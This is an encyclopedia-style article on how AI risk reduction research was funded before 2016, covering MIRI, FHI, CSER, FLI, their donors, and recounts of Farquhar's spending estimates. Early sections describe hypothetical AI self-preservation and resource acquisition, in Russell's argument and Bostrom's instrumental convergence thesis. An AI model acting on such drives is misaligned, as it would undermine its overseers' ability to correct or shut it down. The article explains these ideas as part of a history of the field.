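# Funding and neglectedness of AI risk reduction research before 2016

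## The field before 2016: the worry, the institutes and the people

AI risk reduction research is technical, strategic or policy research meant to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes very great harm. Many writers of the time called it "AI safety". At the end of 2015 the field still consisted of half a dozen small institutes, a few university researchers and a handful of donors, and its total funding was a few million dollars a year.

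### The worry

These people worried that a very capable AI system might pursue a goal its designers had specified wrongly, or that somebody might use powerful AI to attack or control others. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the American charity evaluator GiveWell judged that the two dangers could be equally important, but noted that the most active institutes had concentrated on the first.

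Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, illustrated the first danger with a factory AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which ends up converting the Earth into paperclips. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, described the general mechanism in a passage that GiveWell quoted at length. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because it can gain from doing so and the objective doesn't count the harm. For example, a program that schedules deliveries and scores itself only on speed and fuel will cut the drivers' sleep to save a minute. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system will also prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, simply because both help it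 finish its task. None of this requires malice or misunderstanding, since the system may know what people wanted and still pursue the goal they gave it.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford and an adviser to GiveWell's researchers, gave reasons to doubt that fixing an AI system's goal after something went wrong would be enough. Most of the recent progress in AI had come from machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. When such a system has a false belief, it makes wrong predictions and the data correct it, but wrong values get no such correction. Steinhardt also thought that these systems might change too quickly for trial and error, and that engineers had no equivalent of the short list of properties, such as tensile strength, that they use to certify a bridge.

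The second danger covers mass surveillance, cyberattacks and the automation of military strategy. If one country expected another to gain such abilities, nuclear deterrence could become less stable. Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher who advised GiveWell and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested that this might be among the most serious, least studied and hardest to address risks.

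GiveWell acknowledged that all of this was speculative. Nobody knew when such systems would arrive, or how quickly they would go from below human ability to above it (in chess, this took decades). It was also unclear whether the first very powerful systems would be agents, which choose actions by their expected consequences, or narrower tools. GiveWell's researchers still thought the danger was plausible enough, and the stakes large enough, to justify preparation.

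People who wanted to help could do roughly three kinds of work. Technical researchers tried to make AI systems robust, predictable and faithful to their designers' goals. Strategy and policy researchers studied how AI was likely to develop and what governments, laboratories and courts should do about it. Outreach meant telling other people about the issue through books, conferences and teaching. The balance among the three differed widely between institutes and changed over time.

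### The institutes

In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the oldest of these institutes, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax filings up to 2006 gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Its emphasis gradually moved towards averting an unfriendly one. For years the institute also did outreach, including an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. It then sold the Summit to Singularity University, and MIRI (2013) announced a new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to prevent confusion between the two organisations. A month later, presenting a new website, MIRI (2013) described a shift of focus away from "movement-building". From then on its staff worked mainly on technical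 research that used more mathematics, formal logic and philosophy than most machine learning does. Nate Soares, who took over as director in June 2015, introduced the institute to donors and sympathisers as one that studied the "technical problems of long-term AI safety".

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and AI was a side interest there in its first years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Sandberg (2024) recalls a group of three salaried researchers besides the director. Their first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement, and they sometimes wrote on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI held its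 first conference explicitly on AI in January 2011, and in 2011 and 2012 it hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers. Because most of FHI's early output was on other subjects, counting all of it as AI risk work would overstate how much was done in those years.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) grew out of a conversation about global catastrophe between the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in a Copenhagen taxi (CSER 2021). They brought in Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and announced the centre in November 2012. It had no premises or long-term funding at the time, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, published some months later. FHI staff helped with the first grant applications, and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the centre's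 executive director while still working in Oxford. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015 (CSER, *About us*), so for almost the whole period CSER had eminent founders and advisers but hardly any research staff.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was younger still, but its volunteers moved faster. Tallinn founded it with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the statistician Viktoriya Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark. They held a launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2014. FLI did organising and publicity work, gave out grants from 2015, and did little research of its own.

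Two other organisations were less central to the field. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett set up the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 as a small American think tank that studies AI alongside nuclear war and other catastrophes. GiveWell's table, which listed only a selection of organisations, left it out. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence came from within the mainstream AI profession. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft and a former president of the main American AI society, the AAAI, wrote its framing document in 2014, and its first study panel reported in 2016, according to *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024). The study covered every effect of AI on how people live and work. Horvitz included loss of control over AI systems among its many topics and asked what research investments might address it.

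Of these six, only MIRI was devoted solely to AI risk. FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute worked on threats to humanity in general, and Stanford's study covered AI in general. Any total for the field depends on how much of each one's work counts as AI risk research.

### Effective altruism and the Open Philanthropy Project

Much of the interest in these institutes came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Toby Ord, who was also a researcher at FHI, and William MacAskill developed many of its ideas in Oxford. In an early paper, Ord showed that health programmes for poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by orders of magnitude, so a donor who does not compare them could easily lose 99% of the good the money might have done. According to Sandberg, effective altruists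 got the idea that existential risk deserves attention from FHI, which in turn picked up their habit of choosing research topics by counterfactual effect, meaning the difference a piece of work makes compared with what would have happened without it.

GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, applied the same kind of comparison to charities, at first mainly ones working on global health and poverty. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The two organisations created the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, to look for causes where the evidence was thinner but the stakes might be higher. The 2015 overview of AI risk was part of that search.

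The people who did the searching already knew the institutes well. Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt had held a strategy conversation with MIRI in 2013, and GiveWell's staff had been talking to Tallinn since 2011. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI from 2011 until Soares took over, was a GiveWell research analyst by August 2015. The overview referred readers to a set of replies to sceptics that Muehlhauser had compiled, though not as part of the job, according to the overview. Several of the overview's footnotes rest on informal conversations, some without public notes.

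This closeness helped the grantmaker understand arguments that an ordinary foundation would have needed years to learn. It also meant that a former head of MIRI worked for the organisation judging MIRI's field. GiveWell did seek views from outside this circle. In early 2014 its staff interviewed Russell and two other senior computer scientists, Tom Dietterich and Tom Mitchell, and searched for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. They reported finding few that convinced them.

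### The book, the conference and the letter

Bostrom's chapter grew into a book, *Superintelligence*, which was published in 2014 and became a bestseller. Its central argument has three parts. First, AI could go from human-level to far more intelligent quickly enough for one system to gain a decisive lead and shape the future alone. Second, high intelligence does not bring good values with it, so a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, including calculating the decimals of pi. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis. Third, almost any final goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and remove threats, which he called the instrumental convergence thesis. Humans may be threats, and their bodies contain matter the agent could use. The first part matters a good deal because a slow transition would leave people time to notice a bad goal and correct it. Bostrom thought a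 fast or medium transition more likely, but did not exclude a slow one.

Scientists and technologists replied to the book in an Edge.org discussion titled "The Myth of AI". Russell complained that many other contributors were answering a weaker argument, about machines that spontaneously become conscious and evil, and ignoring the one about capable systems with badly chosen objectives. GiveWell agreed with him. By then, its researchers had put their own inquiry on hold because they had heard that a conference on the subject was coming.

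The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference on AI safety in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The list of organisers in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows that prominent people in AI were by then involved: Russell, Horvitz, Peter Norvig of Google, and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind sat on the scientific committee. There were 79 participants and no journalists, and nobody was to share anyone's remarks without permission. Most of the programme covered subjects other than catastrophe, including jobs and the economy, the law on autonomous systems, and how and when human-level AI might come. One three-hour session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had Bostrom, Tallinn, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman as speakers, with Yudkowsky on the panel. Much of FHI's research staff attended,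 and so did GiveWell.

FLI listed three outcomes of the meeting: an open letter, an accompanying document of research priorities, and a gift from Musk to fund research grants. The letter became public on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories that day, many of whom had been in San Juan the week before. They included Russell, Dietterich (then president of the AAAI), Horvitz, Norvig and DeepMind's founders. The early list of signatories in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), as printed in *AI Magazine*, also includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning, the method behind much of the recent progress. Five people from MIRI and seven from FHI are on the list too. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the magazine went to press, and about 8,600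 by the end of the year. Those totals are weak evidence of opinion among AI researchers, since the signatories described themselves as anything from computer scientists to filmmakers and health-care professionals.

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is four paragraphs long. Its signatories recommend more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and they add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The words "catastrophe" and "extinction" do not appear, and the most alarming word is "pitfalls". Superintelligence comes up only in the attached priorities document, among many topics from labour economics to software verification. There, the drafters also quoted an earlier AAAI panel that had found "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement of machines beyond human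 level.

Some of the most prominent signatories said they did not expect disaster. Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant to tamp down hysteria in the press (*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*). The article's writer called researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence an "extreme minority". In the same month, Horvitz said of losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen" (ITPro, *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*). In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), a director of a risk institute, explained the letter mainly by recent progress in machine learning and the social problems it was bringing closer. He thought human-level AI was at least decades away, but warned that the time would be needed. The evidence for LeCun's and Bengio's views is only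 second-hand. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, reported that both thought advanced AI was far from imminent and approved of people working on its long-term safety.

A signature was good evidence that a researcher thought work on making AI reliable was respectable and worth expanding, but poor evidence that they believed in catastrophic risk. GiveWell admitted that it could not tell how many signatories meant to endorse research on loss of control. If they did, it reasoned, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, experts had signed without publicly commenting on a grave claim in the accompanying document. GiveWell thought this suggested that the people best placed to examine the claim were not doing so, which was also a reason to invest in preparation.

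The first half of this argument is about how large the risk is, and the second is about how few qualified people were looking at it. That makes the argument more reasonable than it can look, since it can seem that no answer would have counted against it. But it leaves out people like Horvitz, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel on long-term AI futures and put loss of control on Stanford's list, yet still did not expect it to happen. He said this was because people would be "very proactive" in how they fielded AI systems. He was therefore confident that somebody would do the work, and he had just helped to ask for more of it.

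## How much was spent, and how the total is counted

Seb Farquhar estimated in early 2017 that the field had spent $1.75 million in 2014 and $3.28 million in 2015. An equally defensible count gives about $5.6 million for 2015. Nearly all of the difference comes from when one starts to count a grant.

### Pledges, awards, payments and spending

Research money goes through four stages. A donor promises it (a pledge), a funder assigns it to a particular project (an award), the funder transfers it (a payment), and the researchers use it for salaries, travel and equipment (spending). Years can pass between the pledge and the spending.

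For example, Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in January 2015, and on 1 July FLI announced awards to 37 teams. FLI's annual report for 2015, *Making a Difference*, gives the total awarded as $7.1 million, although the 37 grants it lists add up to only $6.7 million. FLI paid out $2.9 million that year. About $2.6 million of this (89%) went to the teams, mostly as first instalments for projects that would run for another year or two. The teams will have spent only part of that by December.

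Adding up announcements therefore gives misleading totals. According to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*, the Open Philanthropy Project awarded FLI $1,186,000 in August 2015 for the same grant programme. Adding Musk's pledge, this award and FLI's own awards would give $18.3 million, with $7.1 million counted twice. A total based on pledges would also have to include the $1 billion that backers promised to the new AI laboratory OpenAI in December 2015, which was far more than all the field's other funding up to then.

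### Narrow and broad counts

The total also depends on whose work it includes. A narrow count covers only people and organisations whose stated aim is to reduce risk from advanced AI. A broad count adds relevant work that people do for other reasons, such as checking that software meets its specification or making machine learning more robust.

Farquhar's count is narrow. He included projects that described themselves as AI safety or that people in the field pointed out to him. For organisations that worked on several subjects, he estimated the relevant share. He left out mainstream research on verification, auditing and transparency because it was much harder to judge its relevance or find its budgets. He also left out near-term AI policy.

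In practice, whether Farquhar counted a project depended partly on who funded it. He counted FLI's $200,000 grant to André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University for faster verification of "cyber-physical systems", meaning machines controlled by software. He would not have counted a similar project funded by an ordinary government grant. But he also left out some FLI grants, including one on autonomous weapons, one on regulating autonomous agents and one for a conference on the future of work.

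A broad count would treat Platzer's project and its government-funded counterpart alike, but someone would have to decide how much of each to count. A tenth of a large research budget can easily exceed a small institute's entire budget, so the total would mostly reflect that decision. Other people can check the narrow count, though it doesn't cover all the useful work being done.

### Farquhar's estimate

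Farquhar first published his figures on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and they also appeared as AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He tried to count money when the work took place, which makes his totals estimates of spending. They roughly double each year, from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. The first two are simple enough to rebuild from their parts (in millions of dollars):

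| | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FHI's new strategy centre | 0 | 0.13 |
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 0.40 |
| Google Brain | 0 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.15 |
| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** |

The 2014 total comes entirely from two institutes. In 2015, MIRI's spending grew by $0.70 million and the three company laboratories added another $0.70 million, which together account for almost all of the increase.

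The MIRI figures are reliable. Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which reproduces the institute's tax data, gives expenses of $947,787 for 2014 and $1,652,563 for 2015. The FHI figure is less reliable, because Farquhar got it from a conversation and it is the same for both years. It makes up 46% of the 2014 total.

Even a reliable figure for an institute's expenses overstates what it spent on research. In 2014 MIRI attributed only $418,511 to its programmes, which included outreach as well as research. The rest of its expenses went to management and fundraising, including $107,971 in legal fees. It is reasonable to include overheads in the cost of a field, but $1.75 million bought less research than the figure might suggest.

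The starting year also affects how fast spending appears to have grown. MIRI spent $1.31 million in 2012, when it still ran its annual conference, and $0.70 million in 2013. Part of the increase over the next two years returned its budget to its 2012 level, although by then much more of the work was technical.

### Companies and missing institutes

Farquhar calculated the companies' spending by estimating how many people worked on safety and multiplying by $300,000 a year, which was meant to cover each person's overheads and computing as well. He called this very rough. At that rate, the $0.70 million for 2015 equals slightly more than two full-time researchers across the three laboratories.

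The assumed cost per company researcher is reasonable. Malo Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in review*, reported that MIRI's research team grew from three people to six during 2015. Dividing MIRI's expenses by six gives $275,000 per researcher, and the true figure is higher because most of the new researchers joined in the second half of the year. Doubling the assumed company cost would raise the 2015 total to about $4.0 million, and halving it would lower the total to $2.9 million. Farquhar also warned about comparisons over time, because a researcher who leaves a poorly funded nonprofit for a company may cost ten times as much in his figures while doing much the same work.

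The $150,000 entry for OpenAI seems too high. That amount would pay for half a researcher for a full year, but OpenAI existed for only about three weeks of 2015. Three weeks at that rate would cost less than $9,000. Farquhar most likely entered a yearly rate without adjusting for OpenAI's start date. Correcting the entry lowers the total by about $0.14 million.

Some other organisations are missing from Farquhar's figures. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) credited CSER and FLI with "substantial outreach" in 2014, but Farquhar recorded no spending by either organisation in 2014 or 2015. He also recorded none by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute until 2016, when its FLI grant appears. CSER had hardly any staff and FLI ran on volunteers, so these gaps are probably small.

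Based on its annual report, FLI spent about $145,000 on conferences and $87,000 on outreach in 2015. Farquhar lists $0.05 million and $0.03 million for these two items in 2016, which is 37% of each 2015 amount and matches the share of FLI's grants that he assigned to 2016. He seems to have spread FLI's own spending over later years by the same formula he used for its grants. But most of the conference money paid for the Puerto Rico meeting, which was over by 5 January 2015.

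### A recount of 2015

How the FLI grants are counted matters much more. Farquhar assumed that the grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later. He reasoned that money often takes months to get through a university's bureaucracy. The one exception was FHI's strategy centre, which had a $1.5 million FLI award. He entered it separately, with $0.13 million of spending in 2015.

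FLI had paid out about $2.6 million by the end of 2015. That is 36% of the $7.1 million it had awarded, almost exactly the share Farquhar assigned to 2016, so in effect he counted the first instalment a year after FLI paid it.

To count payments instead, one adds the $2.58 million to his total and then removes whatever would be in there twice. MIRI received $166,943 from FLI in 2015, as Bourgon reported, and MIRI's expenses are already in the total. So is the strategy centre's $0.13 million. In millions of dollars:

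3.28 + 2.58 − 0.17 − 0.13 = 5.56

The smaller corrections hardly change the total, which is still about $5.5 million. Fixing the OpenAI entry takes off $0.14 million. Dropping the three grants that Farquhar considered out of scope, about 5% of the awards, takes off perhaps $0.12 million more. Including FLI's conference and outreach costs adds $0.23 million.

This total counts payments for the FLI grants and spending for everything else, so it is best read as an upper estimate of the work done in 2015. Farquhar's assumption that the new grantees spent nothing that year is too low, because FLI reported at the end of the year that they were already at work. He was right, though, that grantees cannot use money the day it arrives, especially if they first have to hire somebody. If they had used a quarter of their first instalment by the end of the year, the field's spending in 2015 would have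 been a little under $3.9 million. A sensible guess for the amount of research under way is between $3.3 million and $4 million, though $5.6 million is a better estimate of how much money had reached the field.

The choice also changes the field's apparent growth. With Farquhar's timing, funding doubles in 2015 and doubles again in 2016. Counting every FLI instalment a year earlier barely changes the 2016 total, because the second instalment (31%) replaces the first (37%). Funding then more than triples in 2015, from $1.75 million to $5.6 million, and grows only slightly in 2016, to a little over $6 million. The steady doubling therefore results partly from assuming that all the grantees started late.

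Farquhar knew that regranting, where one funder's money passes through another, could make him count some money twice, so he listed the strategy centre under FHI. One small overlap probably remains in 2016, because he listed MIRI's whole budget of $1.75 million and about $0.11 million of FLI grants to MIRI on separate lines.

### Why MIRI has more than one income for 2014

Reputable sources can give different figures even for one small charity in one year. For 2014, MIRI's review lists $1,237,557 raised and its tax filing lists $1,127,845 in total revenue, and both figures are correct.

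The first figure covers only contributions, and the filing lists the same amount to within a dollar. The filing then adds about $8,000 of other income and subtracts an investment loss of $117,755, which gives the lower total. The review lists about $97,000 in investment gains, interest and dividends, but it leaves out gains and losses on cryptocurrency, which it describes as highly volatile. MIRI held some cryptocurrency, including a large gift of Ripple, and losses on these holdings most likely explain why the filing shows an investment loss.

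The filing contains a third revenue figure, $1,625,725, from MIRI's financial statements. In 2014 MIRI changed from cash accounting, which records money when it arrives or leaves, to accrual accounting, which records it when the organisation earns it or owes it. The switch required a one-off adjustment of $663,840 so that nothing was missed or counted twice, and tax rules spread this over four years. The financial statements included the $497,880 that the tax return deferred to later years, which was not new money from donors.

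Spending is usually the safest of these figures for measuring a field. MIRI's revenue fell by 35% between 2013 and 2014, mainly because it had received one unusually large gift in 2013, while its expenses rose by 35%. Someone who tracked income would conclude that the institute was shrinking in a year when it hired two researchers. The following year, contributions grew by 28% and spending by 74%.

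### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly the Open Philanthropy Project, is now the largest funder by far. The head of its AI safety grantmaking wrote in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than sixty times the higher total for the whole field in 2015.

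For the field as a whole, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders and how much each gives. The amounts add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, though Manifund thinks this makes little difference to the overall picture. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $409 million, more than the $351 million above, because it includes all public grants from two of the organisation's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

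Other estimates are further apart. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) used a baseline of $220 million for "strict AI safety" funding in 2025. That is less than Coefficient Giving alone committed that year, so the model must use a much narrower definition, count money at a later stage than commitment, or both. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. That total must include a good deal outside the areas Coefficient Giving listed, because it had committed $168 million to those areas and described itself and its main partner as a concentrated share of the funding.

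Manifund also runs Trace, a database of AI safety funding. *Announcing Trace* (August 2026) puts the total tracked since 2003 at $2.8 billion. Even by the higher recount, funding in 2014 and 2015 combined was about 0.25% of that. Manifund warns that software assigned most of the cause labels and that totals for funders who don't report their donations are best guesses, so Trace is useful for orders of magnitude but not for fine comparisons.

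These figures measure different things from Farquhar's. He counted spending, while most of the recent figures are commitments or grants, which can cover several years of work. For example, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI, and Farquhar would have spread that amount across those years. He also included spending on safety researchers at companies, which made up a fifth of his 2015 total. Manifund's table covers only philanthropic funders, so it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

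A fairer comparison uses awards and gifts for both periods. In 2015 FLI awarded $7.1 million and other donors gave MIRI about $1.4 million. Using FHI's spending as a substitute for its income brings the total to roughly $9 million. Philanthropic funding in 2025 was $350 million to $570 million, about 40 to 60 times larger without adjusting for inflation. Dividing the 2025 amounts by Farquhar's $3.28 million instead gives 107 to 174 times, but much of the difference comes from comparing commitments with spending.

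## Private donors and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI accounted for about half of Farquhar's total in both 2014 and 2015, and nearly all of its money came from private donors. It had no university support, so its budget depended on recent donations.

### From the first gifts to the sale of the Summit

The institute began accepting donations in April 2001 and stayed tiny for several years. *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of the institute's tax filings that a prospective donor posted on the forum LessWrong, reports a balance of about $32,000 at the end of 2004.

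The institute's income rose when large donors arrived. According to Timelines Wiki, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 of other people's gifts in the winter of 2005–06 and joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006. Most of the money donated in 2007 came from Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). The LessWrong analyst had expected many small gifts and was surprised that the institute relied so heavily on a few people. The institute also had less than a year's spending in reserve, and in 2009 it lost $118,803 to embezzlement.

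In February 2011 the institute's staff told GiveWell (2011) that they had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, of which $250,000 (36% to 50%) came from Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, while visiting fellows received room and board and, in some cases, $1,500 a month.

ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, a database of American nonprofits' tax filings, has figures for the institute from 2010 onwards (in thousands of dollars; total revenue also includes investment and other income):

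| | Contributions | Programme income | Asset sales | Total revenue | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 756 | 159 | 0 | 915 | 440 |
| 2011 | 664 | 282 | 0 | 946 | 430 |
| 2012 | 1,006 | 295 | 332 | 1,634 | 752 |
| 2013 | 1,329 | 1 | 366 | 1,722 | 1,778 |
| 2014 | 1,238 | 7 | −129 | 1,128 | 2,186 |
| 2015 | 1,584 | 22 | 4 | 1,659 | 2,257 |

Until 2012 the institute's programme income came mostly from the Singularity Summit, which began charging registration fees and taking sponsorship in 2008. Programme income was 30% of revenue in 2011. But the conference cost nearly as much as it earned (staff told GiveWell it was "slightly" revenue-positive), so giving it up took little money away from research.

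The Summit may have been worth more as a way to meet future donors, though it wasn't the only way. Timelines Wiki mentions later surveys in which at least four major donors of 2013 had first come across the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky was publishing online.

The sale of the Summit became public in December 2012. The institute reported $332,324 from asset sales that year and $365,806 the next, after none in 2010 or 2011. Some of this money probably came from the Summit sale, but the tax data don't identify the assets, and the 2013 figure could include sales of other assets, such as cryptocurrency.

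### The large donors

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation. All of it should date from before 2016, because Thiel stopped giving in 2015. The 2005–06 challenge and the gifts of 2007 and 2010 add up to $475,000. If Thiel also gave in each of the other years from 2008 to 2014, the remaining gifts averaged about $190,000 a year.

Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar payment systems, gave the institute $526,316 in 2013 and $104,822 in 2014. The first gift was 40% of that year's contributions. Without it, contributions would have fallen by a fifth from 2012, just as the institute gave up its conference and changed its name. McCaleb has given $773,137 in total, so he gave about $142,000 in other years, possibly after 2015.

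Jaan Tallinn's lifetime total, $1,631,447, is almost the same as Thiel's, but much of it may be recent. MIRI lists him among people who have given within the past five years, and the totals on that list include matching funds that a donor's gifts attracted. His best-documented early contribution was a challenge from December 2010 to January 2011, in which he and Edwin Evans, later the chairman of MIRI's board, matched other people's donations up to $125,000. The same caution applies to the lifetime totals of Evans ($639,196) and Loren Merritt ($750,000), a video software developer whom MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also names as a major donor.

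Tallinn's contributions to the field went beyond these gifts. In 2011 he corresponded with Holden Karnofsky about the institute's work, a year before Karnofsky published a long criticism of it. He also co-founded CSER and FLI, helped pay for the Puerto Rico conference, and, like Thiel, invested in DeepMind.

An early gift from a foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, came to public attention much later. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people and organisations, links MIRI to the foundation. MIRI later said the foundation gave $50,000 in 2009 for OpenCog, an open-source AI project that used MIRI's tax-exempt status to receive donations. Epstein approached MIRI again in 2016, and its staff say they turned the money down.

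### Why Thiel stopped

Thiel said in a speech at the Oxford Union that he had lost faith in the institute. New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) partly transcribes the speech. He remembered that the institute had wanted to speed technology up, with some care. By 2015, he said, its people no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast, and it had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He called this a change "from transhumanism to Luddite" and said a despairing post by Yudkowsky in April 2022 had confirmed his suspicion.

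This is probably a fair account of Thiel's disappointment, but he was speaking roughly eight years later, with the 2022 post in mind. He also doesn't mention his decision to stop giving in the transcribed passage. The timing doesn't fit perfectly either, because Thiel was still giving in 2014, after the institute had sold the Summit in 2012 and turned to mathematical research in 2013.

There may also have been a simpler reason. In Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014), Thiel said he looked for gifts that did some good themselves and also drew attention to a wider set of issues. A public conference on the future of technology fit that aim much better than papers on mathematical logic did.

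### The summer appeal of 2015

MIRI usually raised money by having large donors match small ones. For the summer of 2015 it dropped the match, asked the large donors to give directly, and published five targets so that people could see what more money would buy. Soares (2015) set them out as follows:

| Target | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Current operations, plus one to three researchers beyond the three in place and two about to start |
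| $500,000 | Growth to ten core researchers over the year, and side projects such as hiring one or two specialists in type theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science useful for verifying software |
| $1.5 million | A "research steward" who would spend significant time recruiting top mathematicians, and more competitive job offers |
| $3 million | Better basic operations, specialised conferences, programming tournaments and larger reserves |
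| $6 million | A second research team, working in parallel on a different approach |

The appeal raised $631,957 from 263 donors, the most MIRI had raised in one drive. This passed the second target but was 42% of the third. The average gift was about $2,400, but gifts varied widely. In the comments under *MIRI’s 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* (2015), the LessWrong version of the appeal, one donor reported giving $10 and another $25,000, with a further $6,000 to come from an employer. A third reported giving $540 specifically to help reach the type theory goal.

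Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising group started by professional poker players, was a new source of funding that year. MIRI received at least $137,023 through the group and through grants passed on by the Effective Altruism Foundation. Bourgon thought the group's true contribution was closer to $200,000, because some people it advised gave to MIRI directly. The group's lifetime total on MIRI's list is $204,167, so most of its recorded support probably came that year.

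Together with the FLI grants and a one-time anonymous gift of $219,000, this money made up a third of MIRI's contributions in 2015. The rest came to about $1.06 million, 14% less than total contributions the year before. New funders had more than replaced Thiel and McCaleb, but one of their largest gifts would not be repeated, and the FLI grants were due to fall to about $80,000 a year.

### Two totals for 2015

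In January 2016, MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) put grants and contributions for 2015 at about $1.3 million. In July, Bourgon reported $1,584,109. The tax filing matches the July figure to within five dollars, so the January figure was too low.

The January total consisted of $630,000 from the summer appeal, $351,298 from the winter one, about $170,000 from FLI, and $150,000 in other donations. Bourgon's figures for the first three are similar or slightly lower, and they leave $457,007 for other donations. The whole discrepancy is therefore in other donations, which were about $307,000 higher than MIRI had first reported.

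The anonymous gift is the most likely explanation for most of this difference. At $219,000, it was too large to fit in the January category of other donations, and neither appeal's total rose enough for it to have been added later. MIRI may also have left out some of the $80,480 that donors had earmarked for AI Impacts, a separate forecasting project it supported. These two amounts add up to almost the whole difference, but part of the AI Impacts money came from FLI and may already be counted in the grants line.

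In January, MIRI compared its initial figure of $1.3 million in contributions for 2015 with an average of $1 million over the previous five years, which matches its tax filings for 2010 to 2014. The corrected figure is 59% above that average, about twice the increase MIRI first reported.

### Hiring and the choice of research

Because a new researcher needs a salary for years and donors can stop giving at any time, MIRI tried to keep enough money to run for twelve months without new income, and built this reserve into its 2015 targets. At the end of 2011, its net assets would have covered only about five months of spending. By the end of 2013, they would have covered two and a half years, because that year MIRI received McCaleb's gift, made more money from asset sales and cut its spending. It saved $1.02 million in 2013 and was later able to hire before it found a regular source of income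 to replace Thiel.

Soares told donors that funding limited the institute's growth. Funding did limit its longer-term plans, which needed close to $2 million a year by mid-2017, but recruiting and training also limited growth. The summer appeal passed the target for a team of ten, yet more than a year later MIRI had eight full-time researchers. It had slowed hiring in early 2016 to train recent hires, and by summer 2016 it still hadn't hired a type theorist.

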